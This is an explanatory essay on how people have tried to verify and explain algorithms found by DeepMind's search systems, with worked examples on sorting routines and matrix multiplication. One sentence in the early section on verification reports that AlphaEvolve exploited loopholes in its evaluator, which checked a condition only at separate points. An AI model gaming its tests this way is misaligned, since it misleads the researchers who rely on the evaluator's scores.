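# Whether humans could explain algorithms discovered by AI: AlphaDev, AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

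## What the search systems produce and what it takes to explain it

Since 2022, computer searches have found algorithms that beat earlier human work on several old problems. Some multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and some sort short lists with fewer processor instructions. Others build large sets of points that avoid a forbidden pattern, or decide which bin an item should go into. Google DeepMind built the four best-known search systems: AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. These systems propose many candidates and keep the ones that score best. Their output doesn't include an explanation of why the results work, so people have had to find one themselves, with mixed success.

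AI systems increasingly help to design AI models, so people will have to judge parts that no person designed. AlphaEvolve already contributes in peripheral ways. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system sped up the training of the language model it runs on and simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips. The four systems' outputs are the best documented examples so far of machine designs that people have tried to understand. They are an imperfect guide to understanding AI-designed models, because a sorting routine is small and self-contained, while an AI model also contains a vast number of trained weights.

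### The loop

All four systems run the same loop. They propose a candidate, score it with an evaluator, keep it if it scores well, and use the kept candidates to make the next proposal. The evaluator is an automatic test that people write in advance.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain searching over programs with a puzzle about graphs. The goal is to join as many pairs of 50 points as possible with lines, without making a triangle or a cycle of four. Ordinary local search starts from a random graph, adds or removes a line, and keeps the change if the score rises. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead make small changes to a program that draws the graph. A large language model writes the variants, and the evaluator runs each one and scores the resulting graph. Searching over programs matters for understanding because it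 favours objects with compact descriptions. A tidy graph often has a short program, whereas a messy one that happens to score well may not.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch picks two stored programs, labels them version 0 and version 1 in order of score, and prompts a language model to write version 2. FunSearch discards programs that run too long or return something invalid. It stores the rest in several separate populations so that one early success does not displace everything else. Every four hours, it wipes the worse half of the populations and restarts each with the best program from a surviving population. When it chooses programs for the next prompt, it favours short ones among those with identical scores.

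AlphaTensor and AlphaDev descend from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and don't use a language model. They treat designing an algorithm as a single-player game. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search looks ahead, and finished games become training data for the network. These two systems store what they learn from round to round mostly in the network's weights, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep a collection of programs.

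### The four systems and the form of their output

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, October 2022) introduced AlphaTensor, which searches for algorithms by playing a game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents matrix multiplication, and each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication. AlphaTensor aims to reach an array of zeros in few moves, and its output is a table of coefficients that records those moves.

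AlphaDev, which followed in June 2023, produces assembly instructions, the elementary commands a processor executes, such as copying a value or comparing two values. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the search as a game in which each move appends one instruction. The reward combines correctness on test inputs with speed, or with shortness where that is a good proxy for speed.

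FunSearch, from December 2023, writes Python functions of 10 to 20 lines. People supply the surrounding program, and the search fills in the one function that makes the decisions, such as which point to add to a set next. A run draws on the order of a million samples from the language model.

AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. The code it evolves is often a search program, which is then run to find the object people want. In that case there are two outputs to understand, the search program and the object it found.

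### Verified, readable, explained

People easily confuse three claims about a search system's output: that someone has verified it, that someone can read it, and that someone can explain it.

Verification establishes that the output is correct, but how much it establishes depends on the evaluator. AlphaTensor's check amounts to a proof, because when the array reaches zero, the chosen products add up to exactly matrix multiplication for any matrices. For the routine that sorts three numbers, AlphaDev's evaluator tries every unsorted sequence of length three. A packing rule is correct if the items fit in their bins, and its evaluator returns an average score over sample problems, which doesn't show how well the rule does on others. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in its tests, for instance when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive,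 but the test checked it only at separate points.

An output is readable if a person can follow it step by step. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues call FunSearch's programs interpretable, they mean roughly this, that the programs are easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. That standard is low, but meeting it is useful. For example, a few lines of code generate one of their sets, which contains more than 200,000 vectors. In *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) quote Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician and co-author of the FunSearch paper, as saying that he learns something whenever he studies the programs. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve's search programs hard to interpret, though mathematicians could still study the objects those programs found.

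Explaining an output means saying why it works, and readable code may not show that. Geordie Williamson describes an example in the notes to his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026). AlphaEvolve had produced, overnight, a Python program that built surprisingly large hypercubes inside a graph of permutations. Williamson and his collaborators could read the code and see that it performed well, but they did not know why. They spent several days "decompiling" it before they had a construction that made sense to a person. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, had more difficulty with FunSearch's packing rules, which they judged largely opaque even to specialists.

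Mathematicians encountered verification without understanding long before these search systems existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They compiled a list of small arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each arrangement is "reducible", which means that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if every smaller map can. Together, these facts mean that there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that needs five.

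According to *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, a person can check by hand that the list is complete, but not that every arrangement on it is reducible. The computer had to check 1,834 arrangements, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that nobody has since found a proof that a mathematician can check unaided. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) quotes Appel and Haken's tally of what a reader faces, which includes 400 microfiche pages and about 1,200 hours of computer time. So the idea of the proof fits in a paragraph, but the proof also depends on a large number of cases, and the only reason given for believing that these are reducible is that the computer checked them.

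Many mathematicians were unhappy, but the geometer William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that few people doubted the theorem or the proof. He thought the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". Efim Zelmanov similarly says in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) that if a computer approved a proof in which he could see no big ideas, he would probably go on thinking about the problem as if the approval did not exist. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek settled a question about splitting the whole numbers into two classes with a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a checking program has verified but no person has read.

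### A worked example: three multiplications instead of four

A much smaller algorithm, which people found without a search system, shows what an explanation adds. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The usual way to multiply two of them takes four multiplications of real numbers:

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

A formula often credited to Gauss, which Dai and Lim (2022) discuss in *Numerical stability and tensor nuclear norm*, takes three. Compute

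P₁ = ac, P₂ = bd, P₃ = (a + b)(c + d)

The real part is P₁ − P₂ and the imaginary part is P₃ − P₁ − P₂.

For 3 + 2i and 4 + 5i, the products are P₁ = 3 × 4 = 12, P₂ = 2 × 5 = 10 and P₃ = 5 × 9 = 45. The real part is 12 − 10 = 2 and the imaginary part is 45 − 12 − 10 = 23, so the answer is 2 + 23i. The usual method gives the same imaginary part, 3 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 23.

AlphaTensor would output the same algorithm as a table with one row for each multiplication. The first four columns give the coefficients of a, b, c and d in the two factors, and the last two give the coefficient of the product in each part of the answer.

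| Product | a | b | c | d | Real part | Imaginary part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| P₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| P₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone can verify these eighteen numbers. P₃ expands to ac + ad + bc + bd, and subtracting P₁ and P₂ leaves ad + bc, as required. This holds for all values of a, b, c and d, and a reader could check it by rote without seeing where P₃ came from. The same kind of expansion verifies AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices, whose table has 47 rows of 48 numbers, or 2,256 in all.

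The small table works because the answer requires only the sum of ad and bc, not each product separately. One multiplication, P₃, gives the sum of all four products, and the two unwanted ones, ac and bd, can be subtracted because they have already been computed for the real part. This takes three extra additions or subtractions. As Dai and Lim point out, that isn't worthwhile for a single pair of numbers. It is worthwhile when a, b, c and d are themselves large matrices, because multiplying matrices takes far more computation than adding them.

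Nothing in this reasoning depends on i. Replace it with an unknown x:

(a + bx)(c + dx) = ac + (ad + bc)x + bdx²

The same three products give all three coefficients. With the numbers above, (3 + 2x)(4 + 5x) = 12 + 23x + 10x². Setting x = 10 gives 23 × 54 = 1,242. Applying the trick repeatedly to the halves of long numbers gives Karatsuba's fast method for multiplying integers. Setting x = i turns the last term into −10 and gives 2 + 23i again.

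Polynomials also show the idea in a more general form. P₁ is the value of the product polynomial at x = 0, P₃ is its value at x = 1, and P₂ is its leading coefficient. Three such facts determine a polynomial with three coefficients, and each takes one multiplication to find. The product of two polynomials of degree two has five coefficients, so it needs only five multiplications, where the schoolbook method uses nine (not counting multiplications by fixed constants).

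The better version even makes sense of a formula that looks arbitrary. Dai and Lim give another way to multiply complex numbers with three products, and it is full of square roots of 3:

(a + b/√3)(c + d/√3), (a − b/√3)(c − d/√3), bd

These are the values at x = 1/√3 and x = −1/√3, plus the leading coefficient again. Any nonzero pair t and −t would give a correct method, but Dai and Lim chose 1/√3 to limit rounding error. They use a "growth factor" to measure how much a method can magnify errors. It is about 4.83 for Gauss's formula and 4 for theirs, the smallest possible. Someone who had only the coefficients could confirm that the formula works but would not know why 3 appears in it.

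### Four tests of explanation

An account of why an output works can sound convincing and be empty, so it helps to ask what people can do with it. There are four things to try:

- Predict how the output will behave. The idea above tells a reader in advance that the trick will pay for matrices and not for single numbers.
- Derive the output from a stated idea, as with P₃ from the remark that only a sum is needed.
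- Extend the idea to new cases, such as polynomials of higher degree.
- Simplify or improve the output. Moving the points to ±1/√3 gives the same saving with less rounding error.

Prediction is the oldest of these tests. Herrmann and Pallez quote a 2016 definition by Kim and colleagues, which calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The next two tests follow Herrmann and Pallez's criteria for a scientifically interesting idea: it should give insight into why a method works, people should be able to communicate it apart from the code, and it should have the potential to guide the design of new methods. The improvement test reflects what researchers have done in practice when they understood something. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a symmetry in a FunSearch program, restricted the search to symmetric objects and found better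 ones. Herrmann and Pallez worked out a simpler packing rule that beat the evolved ones.

An account that passes any one of these tests counts as an explanation, but the tests are not equally demanding. Prediction is a weak test if it only means tracing code by hand, since a person can work out what a ten-line rule will do with the next item without knowing why the rule does well overall. Herrmann and Pallez therefore set a stricter test, which is whether a reader of the code would have foreseen that it beats the standard rule. Derivation is vulnerable to reasons made up after the fact. Extension is harder to fake, because a made-up reason is unlikely to produce a working method for a case that nobody has searched. Improvement is somewhere in between, because more computer time can also improve a result without anyone understanding it.

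A failure to explain a result is harder to interpret than a success. If no account passes, perhaps nobody has tried hard enough. Williamson's program, for example, would have gone unexplained if he had stopped after a day. There may also be no short explanation to find. Georgiev and colleagues allow for problems whose best solution has no simple description, even as a program, and in such a case the list of numbers may be the only description.

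## AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev's routines for sorting a few numbers have a short explanation. They leave out a few instructions that the best human versions include, and people have worked out why those instructions are unnecessary. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp turned the reason into a general method in *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level* (2024). The method shortens routines that sort far more numbers than AlphaDev's, and in one case it beats AlphaDev.

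A typical sorting function splits a long list into smaller and smaller pieces, then uses a special routine to sort each piece once it has only a few numbers. These routines run so often that saving one instruction is worth some effort.

### From compare-and-swap to processor instructions

The human routines that AlphaDev had to beat were sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps, each of which compares the values in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three steps can sort any three numbers A, B and C by comparing B with C, then A with C, then A with B. The list 2, 3, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3 after the first step, stays the same in the second, and becomes 1, 2, 3 in the third. The sequence of steps never depends on the numbers, so the code can be branchless, meaning that the processor follows the same path through it every time.

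People don't understand sorting networks especially well either. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp say there are few intuitions about how they work, and that researchers found many of the best ones by trial and error or by adjusting earlier ones. The smallest networks for up to eight numbers date from the 1960s. Researchers needed another 50 years and a computer search to establish that sorting nine numbers takes 25 steps.

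On an x86 processor, the numbers sit in registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. A compare-and-swap of A and C takes four instructions and a spare register, T:

1. Copy A into T.
2. Compare A with C.
3. If A ≥ C, copy C into T.
4. If A ≥ C, copy A into C.

T now holds the smaller number and C the larger, while register A still holds its old value. Lines 3 and 4 are "conditional moves", which copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result.

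The three steps for three numbers therefore take 12 instructions. Loading the numbers from memory takes three more and storing them takes another three, which makes 18. The best network for four numbers has five steps and takes 28 instructions, and the best for five numbers has nine steps and takes 46.

### The swap move

AlphaDev sorted three numbers in 17 instructions and five numbers in 42. For four numbers it only matched the human 28. Mankowitz and colleagues traced the saving for three numbers to the last two steps of the network, and named it the "AlphaDev swap move". The first of those two steps is the compare-and-swap of A and C above. The second compares T, the smaller of those two, with B, and can put the result back in register A:

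5. Copy T into A.
6. Compare T with B.
7. If T ≥ B, copy B into A.
8. If T ≥ B, copy T into B.

AlphaDev leaves out line 5. This is safe because the network has already compared B with C, so B ≤ C. If T ≥ B, line 7 overwrites register A, so the value line 5 put there doesn't matter. If T < B, then T is also smaller than C. Since T is the smaller of A and C, it must be A, which register A already holds.

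Mankowitz and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of the result. The first output should be the smallest of the three numbers, min(A, B, C). When B ≤ C, C can't be smaller than B, so min(A, B) equals min(A, B, C).

The table follows the shortened code on two inputs. The first satisfies B ≤ C and the second doesn't.

| Input | Stage | A | T | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 3 | Start | 2 | – | 1 | 3 |
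| | After lines 1–4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| | After lines 6–8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Start | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| | After lines 1–4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| | After lines 6–8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The first input ends as 1, 2, 3, but the second ends as 2, 3, 2, with the 1 left in the spare register. With line 5, the second result would have been 1, 3, 2, which is still out of order but contains all three numbers. The complete routine never loses a number this way, because the first step of the network turns 2, 3, 1 into 2, 1, 3.

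The condition is easy to miss when reading the code alone. In the announcement *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) wrote that the system skips a step "in a way that looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". A few days later, in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, the programmer Justine Tunney (2023) typed in the published instructions, ran them on 3, 1, 2 and got 2, 1, 3. She then found a comment giving the condition in DeepMind's C++ version, and realised that she had only the last part of a sorting routine. (Her transcription also reverses the condition to B ≥ C, so it does sort 3, 2, 1.) After restoring the first step, she found that the routine worked equally well with or without the extra copy.

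AlphaDev builds each program from scratch. Tunney guessed that it deletes instructions at random to see whether anything breaks, which is close to another method that Mankowitz and colleagues tried. They ran a random search that made small edits to a near-optimal program, such as the standard network. This search found programs as short as AlphaDev's for sorting three, four and five numbers, but it failed to find them when it had to start from scratch.

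### The copy move and VarSort4

The "AlphaDev copy move" comes from a sorting network for eight numbers, where AlphaDev saved one instruction in total. Part of that network takes four numbers, A, B, C and D. It compares A with D, then the smaller of those with C, then the smallest so far with B. The second output should be max(B, min(A, C, D)).

Earlier steps guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C), so D can't change the minimum, and max(B, min(A, C)) gives the same answer as the full formula, max(B, min(A, C, D)). With A = 2, B = 1, C = 4 and D = 3, both give 2. Exchanging A and D, so that A = 3 and D = 2, breaks the guarantee. The full formula still gives 2, but the short one gives 3, and the four outputs become 1, 3, 4, 3. As with the swap move, one number is lost (2) and another appears twice (3).

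The guarantee is harder to see here than in the network for three numbers, where a single earlier step provides it. Mankowitz and colleagues say that "one can show" it but don't give the derivation.

AlphaDev changed VarSort4, which sorts a list of up to four numbers, in a different way. The human version checks the length of the list and calls a separate sorting network for two, three or four numbers. AlphaDev's version also handles two numbers separately, but for anything longer it sorts the first three numbers straight away. If there is a fourth, it then puts that number in its place using a routine that is simpler than a full four-number sort, because the first three are already in order.

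This cut the length from 66 instructions to 37, but the idea is old. Insertion sort works this way, and libc++, a widely used C++ library, sorts four items the same way when they are not plain numbers.

Shorter code isn't always faster when it contains branches. Mankowitz and colleagues measured the correlation between length and running time in programs that their random search had generated. It was at least 0.98 for the branchless routines, but −0.02 for VarSort4 and −0.68 for VarSort5, so longer VarSort5 programs tended to be faster. They therefore also trained AlphaDev on measured time, and the resulting VarSort4 took about 5% less time than the human version.

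### The C++ version

DeepMind's researchers used the swap move well before they published the paper. Gelmi (2022) submitted the routines to libc++ in January 2022, in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, and said they came from reinforcement learning. Klauser (2022) recorded the merge that April under the same title.

AlphaDev produced assembly code, but the library needed C++, so the researchers had to reverse engineer the assembly. To sort five numbers, they chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++.

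The swap move is still in libc++, which the LLVM project maintains, as a small function called `__partially_sorted_swap`. According to a comment above it, the function assumes that the second and third items are already in order. The routine for three numbers uses the function once, the routine for five uses it three times, and the routine for four doesn't use it. Each use saves one instruction, which accounts for the drop from 18 instructions to 17 for three numbers and from 46 to 43 for five.

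The same copy of the source includes LLVM's *Libc++ 23.0.0 (In-Progress) Release Notes*, so the code was still in the library during the development of version 23. According to LLVM's change log, the maintainers simplified the surrounding code in August 2024 and reversed the change in September because it had caused a slowdown. They restored the simpler version in October because it had also made larger sorts faster. The library uses the branchless routines only to sort number types in ordinary ascending or descending order.

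Mankowitz and colleagues report that the patch made sorting up to 70% faster for five numbers and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. They credit both the swap move and the branchless code. Their detailed results suggest that most of the gain came from the branchless code. The old libc++ routines contained branches, and the routine for four numbers improved about as much as the others, even though it used no swap move. On an Intel Skylake processor with 32-bit integers, running time fell by 55% for three numbers, 64% for four and 71% for five.

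Conditional instructions on ARM processors can write their result to a third register, so, as Tunney points out, a compare-and-swap needs no copy. The swap move therefore has nothing to remove, yet the three-number routine took 51% less time on ARM than the old one.

The effect on long lists is less certain. On the Intel processor, sorting 262,144 floating-point numbers became about 1% slower. Tunney tried the small routines inside her own sorting function, which processed 255 megabytes a second with them and 275 without. So the swap move explains why AlphaDev's code is shorter, but little of the widely reported speedup.

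### One pattern behind the savings

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp examined all of AlphaDev's fixed-length routines, which sort up to eight numbers. They found that each was the ordinary translation of a sorting network, except that some compare-and-swap steps lacked their initial copy. The swap move and the copy move are both examples of this omission.

The copied value is used only if no swap happens, because a swap makes the next instruction overwrite it. An initial copy is therefore redundant if some register already holds the same value whenever no swap happens. In AlphaDev's programs, that register was always the one left over from the previous comparison at the same position, like register A in the example above.

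This gives a test that a computer can apply to every step of any network. It collects everything the earlier steps guarantee, assumes that no swap happens, and asks whether the two registers must be equal. For three numbers the question is whether

T < B, B ≤ C and T = min(A, C) together imply T = A.

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp looked for removable instructions with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether one set of mathematical conditions implies another. They couldn't just search for copies of AlphaDev's examples, because in larger networks the reason an instruction can be removed may depend on many steps. In one network for five numbers, it depends on five comparisons.

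The solver became too slow for large networks, so they proved that it is enough to consider registers that hold only 0 or 1. Suppose the copy is needed. Then for some input, T < B but T is not equal to A, and since T = min(A, C), T must be smaller than A. Replace every number up to T with 0 and every larger number with 1. All the relations between the registers still hold, and T and A still differ, because T is now 0 and A is now 1. So any counterexample can be turned into one made only of zeros and ones. Checking only zeros and ones was at least ten times faster on the larger networks.

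Shortcuts of this kind need a proof, because a similar one fails. A sorting network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, but Mankowitz and colleagues showed that this isn't true of programs made from individual instructions. They give a 26-instruction program for four numbers that sorts every list of zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. Testing only lists of zeros and ones would have produced a false record, since the best correct program they had took 28 instructions. They then proved that these tests are sufficient if every conditional move handles values within the range of the two numbers just compared. For six numbers, this reduced the tests from 4,683 lists to 64.

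Here is how the general method compares with AlphaDev, in total instructions:

| Numbers to sort | Standard network | AlphaDev | Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 43 |
| 6 | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| 7 | 78 | 76 | 74 |
| 8 | 92 | 91 | 91 |

The method found two savings that AlphaDev had missed for seven numbers, but it missed one of AlphaDev's savings for five. AlphaDev's 42-instruction program for five numbers also reuses a register filled while loading the numbers from memory, and the method considers only registers that hold the results of comparisons. The same principle covers this saving, and Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp see no reason why their program couldn't find it too, but they hadn't added that case.

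They then applied the method to networks for 9 to 128 numbers, generated with Kenneth Batcher's standard 1968 construction. The number of instructions they could remove grew roughly in proportion to the size of the list. A routine for 32 numbers saves at least 17 instructions per run, although the shortened routines also need more registers. For networks of up to 64 numbers, they checked whether any other register could do the same job and found no further savings.

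This is close to the best explanation one could expect of a search system's output. It derives the savings from one idea, improves one of AlphaDev's results and, most convincingly, extends the savings to sizes AlphaDev never tried, up to 128 numbers.

### Is 17 really the minimum?

Mankowitz and colleagues also wrote that they had proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. The proof had to cover about 10³² programs and took more than three days, even with ways of skipping hopeless candidates.

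*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents two programs that are shorter than AlphaDev's. The first has 14 instructions and uses a loop. It sorts the first two numbers and compares the larger one with the third. If the third is smaller, it swaps them and repeats. A loop is an obvious way to shorten code, so Neri also wrote a 15-instruction program without branches. This one compares all three pairs, combines the results into a single number, and uses that number to look up each item's position in a small table.

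Neri's programs refute the claim as Mankowitz and colleagues worded it, but not a narrower claim about programs built only from copies, comparisons and conditional moves. His first program needs jumps, and his second needs arithmetic instructions and a table.

Ullrich and Hack settled the narrower claim in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2024). Their search builds programs one instruction at a time and tracks the register contents for all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. It drops a partial program as soon as a number is lost in any of the six cases, as happened with 2, 3, 1 above. It also merges programs that leave the registers in the same state. Testing these six orderings is enough to prove a finished program correct, because the program contains no constants and can only compare its inputs with each other.

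Ullrich and Hack found that the shortest programs have 11 instructions, not counting the three loads and three stores, so 17 is the minimum under these rules. There are 5,602 such programs, which use only 23 distinct combinations of commands. Many differ only in the order of their instructions or the names of their registers. They don't say how many of the 23 combinations depend on the swap move.

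A two-week search of every possible 19-instruction program on a notebook computer found none that sorts four numbers. The minimum is therefore 20 instructions, or 28 with loads and stores, which is the length of the ordinary sorting network. AlphaDev failed to shorten this routine because no shorter one exists.

Ullrich and Hack also found this saving using processor instructions that return the smaller or larger of two numbers. With these, a compare-and-swap takes three instructions instead of four, so the network for three numbers takes nine. Their search found a program with eight, which again omits the last copy.

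Programs of the same length can differ considerably in speed. Of the 5,602 equally short programs in Ullrich and Hack's test, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.9, while AlphaDev's took 6.7. The instruction that the swap move removes also takes little time to run. It copies a value between registers, which modern processors can do by relabelling the registers, so removing it mainly saves the work of fetching and decoding it.

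This helps explain Neri's other objection, that AlphaDev's routine isn't the fastest. He wrote a plain C++ version, so simple, he thought, that someone had probably written it before. Recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, yet AlphaDev's routine took 6% to 29% longer in his tests.

Ullrich and Hack's results were more mixed. When they ran the routines in isolation, Neri's best entry, which has 18 instructions, took 7.1 milliseconds, slightly longer than AlphaDev's. But his 15-instruction program was about 1% faster than AlphaDev's inside quicksort and about 6% faster inside mergesort. Which routine is fastest depends on the surrounding code, and nobody has offered an explanation that predicts the result.

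### Outside sorting

AlphaDev also worked on decoding VarInt, a format that stores small whole numbers in fewer bytes than large ones. The top bit of each byte indicates whether another byte follows. The format stores 300 in two bytes, the first of which is 10101100, or 172. Human code normally tests the top bit with one instruction and clears it with another. AlphaDev found that subtracting 128 can do both, since it leaves 44 and sets a flag that later instructions can check. The program subtracts a larger power of two for later bytes.

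The complete routine has 27 instructions instead of 31 and runs about three times as fast on single values. The evaluator checked it on only 80 inputs, but anyone who knows how binary subtraction works can see why the trick is correct.

The hash function that AlphaDev found for Abseil, an open-source C++ library from Google, has no comparable explanation. A hash function turns a key, such as a user name, into a number that a program uses to find the associated data. Mankowitz and Michi report that AlphaDev's version was 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes. They say it was released in Abseil in 2023 and estimate that it runs trillions of times a day.

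A good hash function should be fast, but it should also avoid collisions, which occur when two keys produce the same number and the program has to do extra work to tell them apart. Six short tests can prove that a routine sorts any three numbers, but no practical set of tests can show that a hash function will do well on every collection of keys. Real keys often follow patterns, and a function that spreads random keys evenly may do badly on keys such as consecutive serial numbers.

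Mankowitz and Michi give neither an argument nor test results to show that the new hash function avoids collisions. The AlphaDev paper mentions hashing only as a possible application, in which the system would score candidates on collisions as well as speed. If the researchers scored candidates this way, they tested how well the function avoids collisions, but they may have had no reason to expect the result. Their account doesn't settle whether they had such a reason, and readers can't use it to predict which keys will collide or to adapt the function to keys of other lengths.

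## Matrix multiplication schemes from AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

People have explained some of the matrix multiplication schemes that AI systems have found, but not the two best-known ones. AlphaTensor's developers saw a pattern in its schemes for one special kind of matrix and turned it into a rule for every size. The two best-known schemes multiply 4 × 4 matrices, using 47 multiplications in AlphaTensor's case and 48 in AlphaEvolve's. Mathematicians have verified both and rewritten the second in more useful forms, but nobody appears to have published an explanation of why so few multiplications are enough.

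Schemes found by hand can also be hard to explain. Volker Strassen found one in 1969 that is much smaller than the machine-made schemes, yet decades passed before anyone gave a transparent derivation of it.

### Strassen's seven products

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices A and B combines each row of A with each column of B. The top-left entry of the answer is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, and the other three entries follow the same pattern, which makes eight multiplications. Strassen's scheme takes seven:

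| Product | Factor from A | Factor from B | Add to | Subtract from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p₁ | a₁₁ | b₁₂ − b₂₂ | c₁₂, c₂₂ | – |
| p₂ | a₁₁ + a₁₂ | b₂₂ | c₁₂ | c₁₁ |
| p₃ | a₂₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ | c₂₁ | c₂₂ |
| p₄ | a₁₂ − a₂₂ | b₂₁ + b₂₂ | c₁₁ | – |
| p₅ | a₁₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ + b₂₂ | c₁₁, c₂₂ | – |
| p₆ | a₂₂ | b₂₁ − b₁₁ | c₁₁, c₂₁ | – |
| p₇ | a₂₁ − a₁₁ | b₁₁ + b₁₂ | c₂₂ | – |

The top-right entry, c₁₂, is p₁ + p₂, which expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as required. The top-left entry uses four products. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂ = −30 + 65 + 8 − 24 = 19, which equals 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

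The entries can be matrices too, because every product keeps the factor from A on the left. Two 4 × 4 matrices can each be split into four 2 × 2 blocks. The scheme then needs seven block products, and applying it again to each of them brings the total to 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For n × n matrices, repeating this process makes the number of multiplications grow like n^2.81 instead of n³.

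### A scheme as a sum of simple arrays

AlphaTensor tries to reduce a three-dimensional array, called the matrix multiplication tensor, to zero. For 2 × 2 matrices, the tensor has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each choice of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the answer C. A cell contains 1 if the product of its A and B entries is one of the terms added to get its C entry, and 0 otherwise. There are eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

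Each multiplication in a scheme contributes an array of its own, a "rank-one term". The number in each of its cells is the product of three coefficients, one for the entry of A, one for the entry of B and one for the entry of C. For example, p₁ multiplies a₁₁ by b₁₂ − b₂₂ and goes into both c₁₂ and c₂₂, so its array has four cells that aren't zero:

| Entries | Value in p₁'s array | Value in the tensor |
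| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁₁, b₁₂, c₁₂ | 1 | 1 |
| a₁₁, b₁₂, c₂₂ | 1 | 0 |
| a₁₁, b₂₂, c₁₂ | −1 | 0 |
| a₁₁, b₂₂, c₂₂ | −1 | 0 |

Only the first of these is needed, and the other six products have to cancel the rest. A set of rank-one terms that adds up exactly to the tensor is called a decomposition, and every decomposition gives a correct multiplication scheme. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of terms in any decomposition, which is 7 for 2 × 2 matrices.

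Anyone can verify a decomposition by adding up the cells. For 4 × 4 matrices, there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 of them. As with the table for complex numbers, the check confirms that the unwanted parts cancel but doesn't explain why seven products would be enough.

### Deriving Strassen's scheme

Grochow and Moore (2016), in *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits*, derived Strassen's scheme from symmetry. A follow-up, *Designing Strassen's algorithm* (2017), presents the construction in its simplest form, which starts from an equilateral triangle.

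The argument is easiest to follow for a single number, trace(ABC), where C is now any third matrix and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. If C has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, trace(ABC) is one of the entries of AB. A formula for trace(ABC) is therefore a multiplication scheme if each term multiplies one number from A, one from B and one from C. The scheme multiplies the first two numbers, and the third determines which entries of AB their product contributes to.

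Take three vectors of length 1, w₁, w₂ and w₃, that point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. They have two useful properties. They add up to zero, and any vector x in the plane can be rebuilt from them, as two thirds of the sum of (x·wᵢ)wᵢ. Write A[i,j] for the number wᵢ·(Awⱼ), and likewise for B and C. Using the second property three times gives

trace(ABC) = 8/27 × the sum of A[i,j] B[j,k] C[k,i] over all i, j and k.

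Each of i, j and k can be 1, 2 or 3, so this takes 27 products, which is much worse than eight. Now change each term to

(A[i,j] − A[i,i]) (B[j,k] − B[j,j]) (C[k,i] − C[k,k]).

If any two of i, j and k are equal, one of the brackets is zero, so only the six terms in which all three differ remain. The subtractions also introduce unwanted parts, but because the three vectors add up to zero, all of these cancel except −trace(A) × trace(B) × trace(C). Removing that part takes a seventh product.

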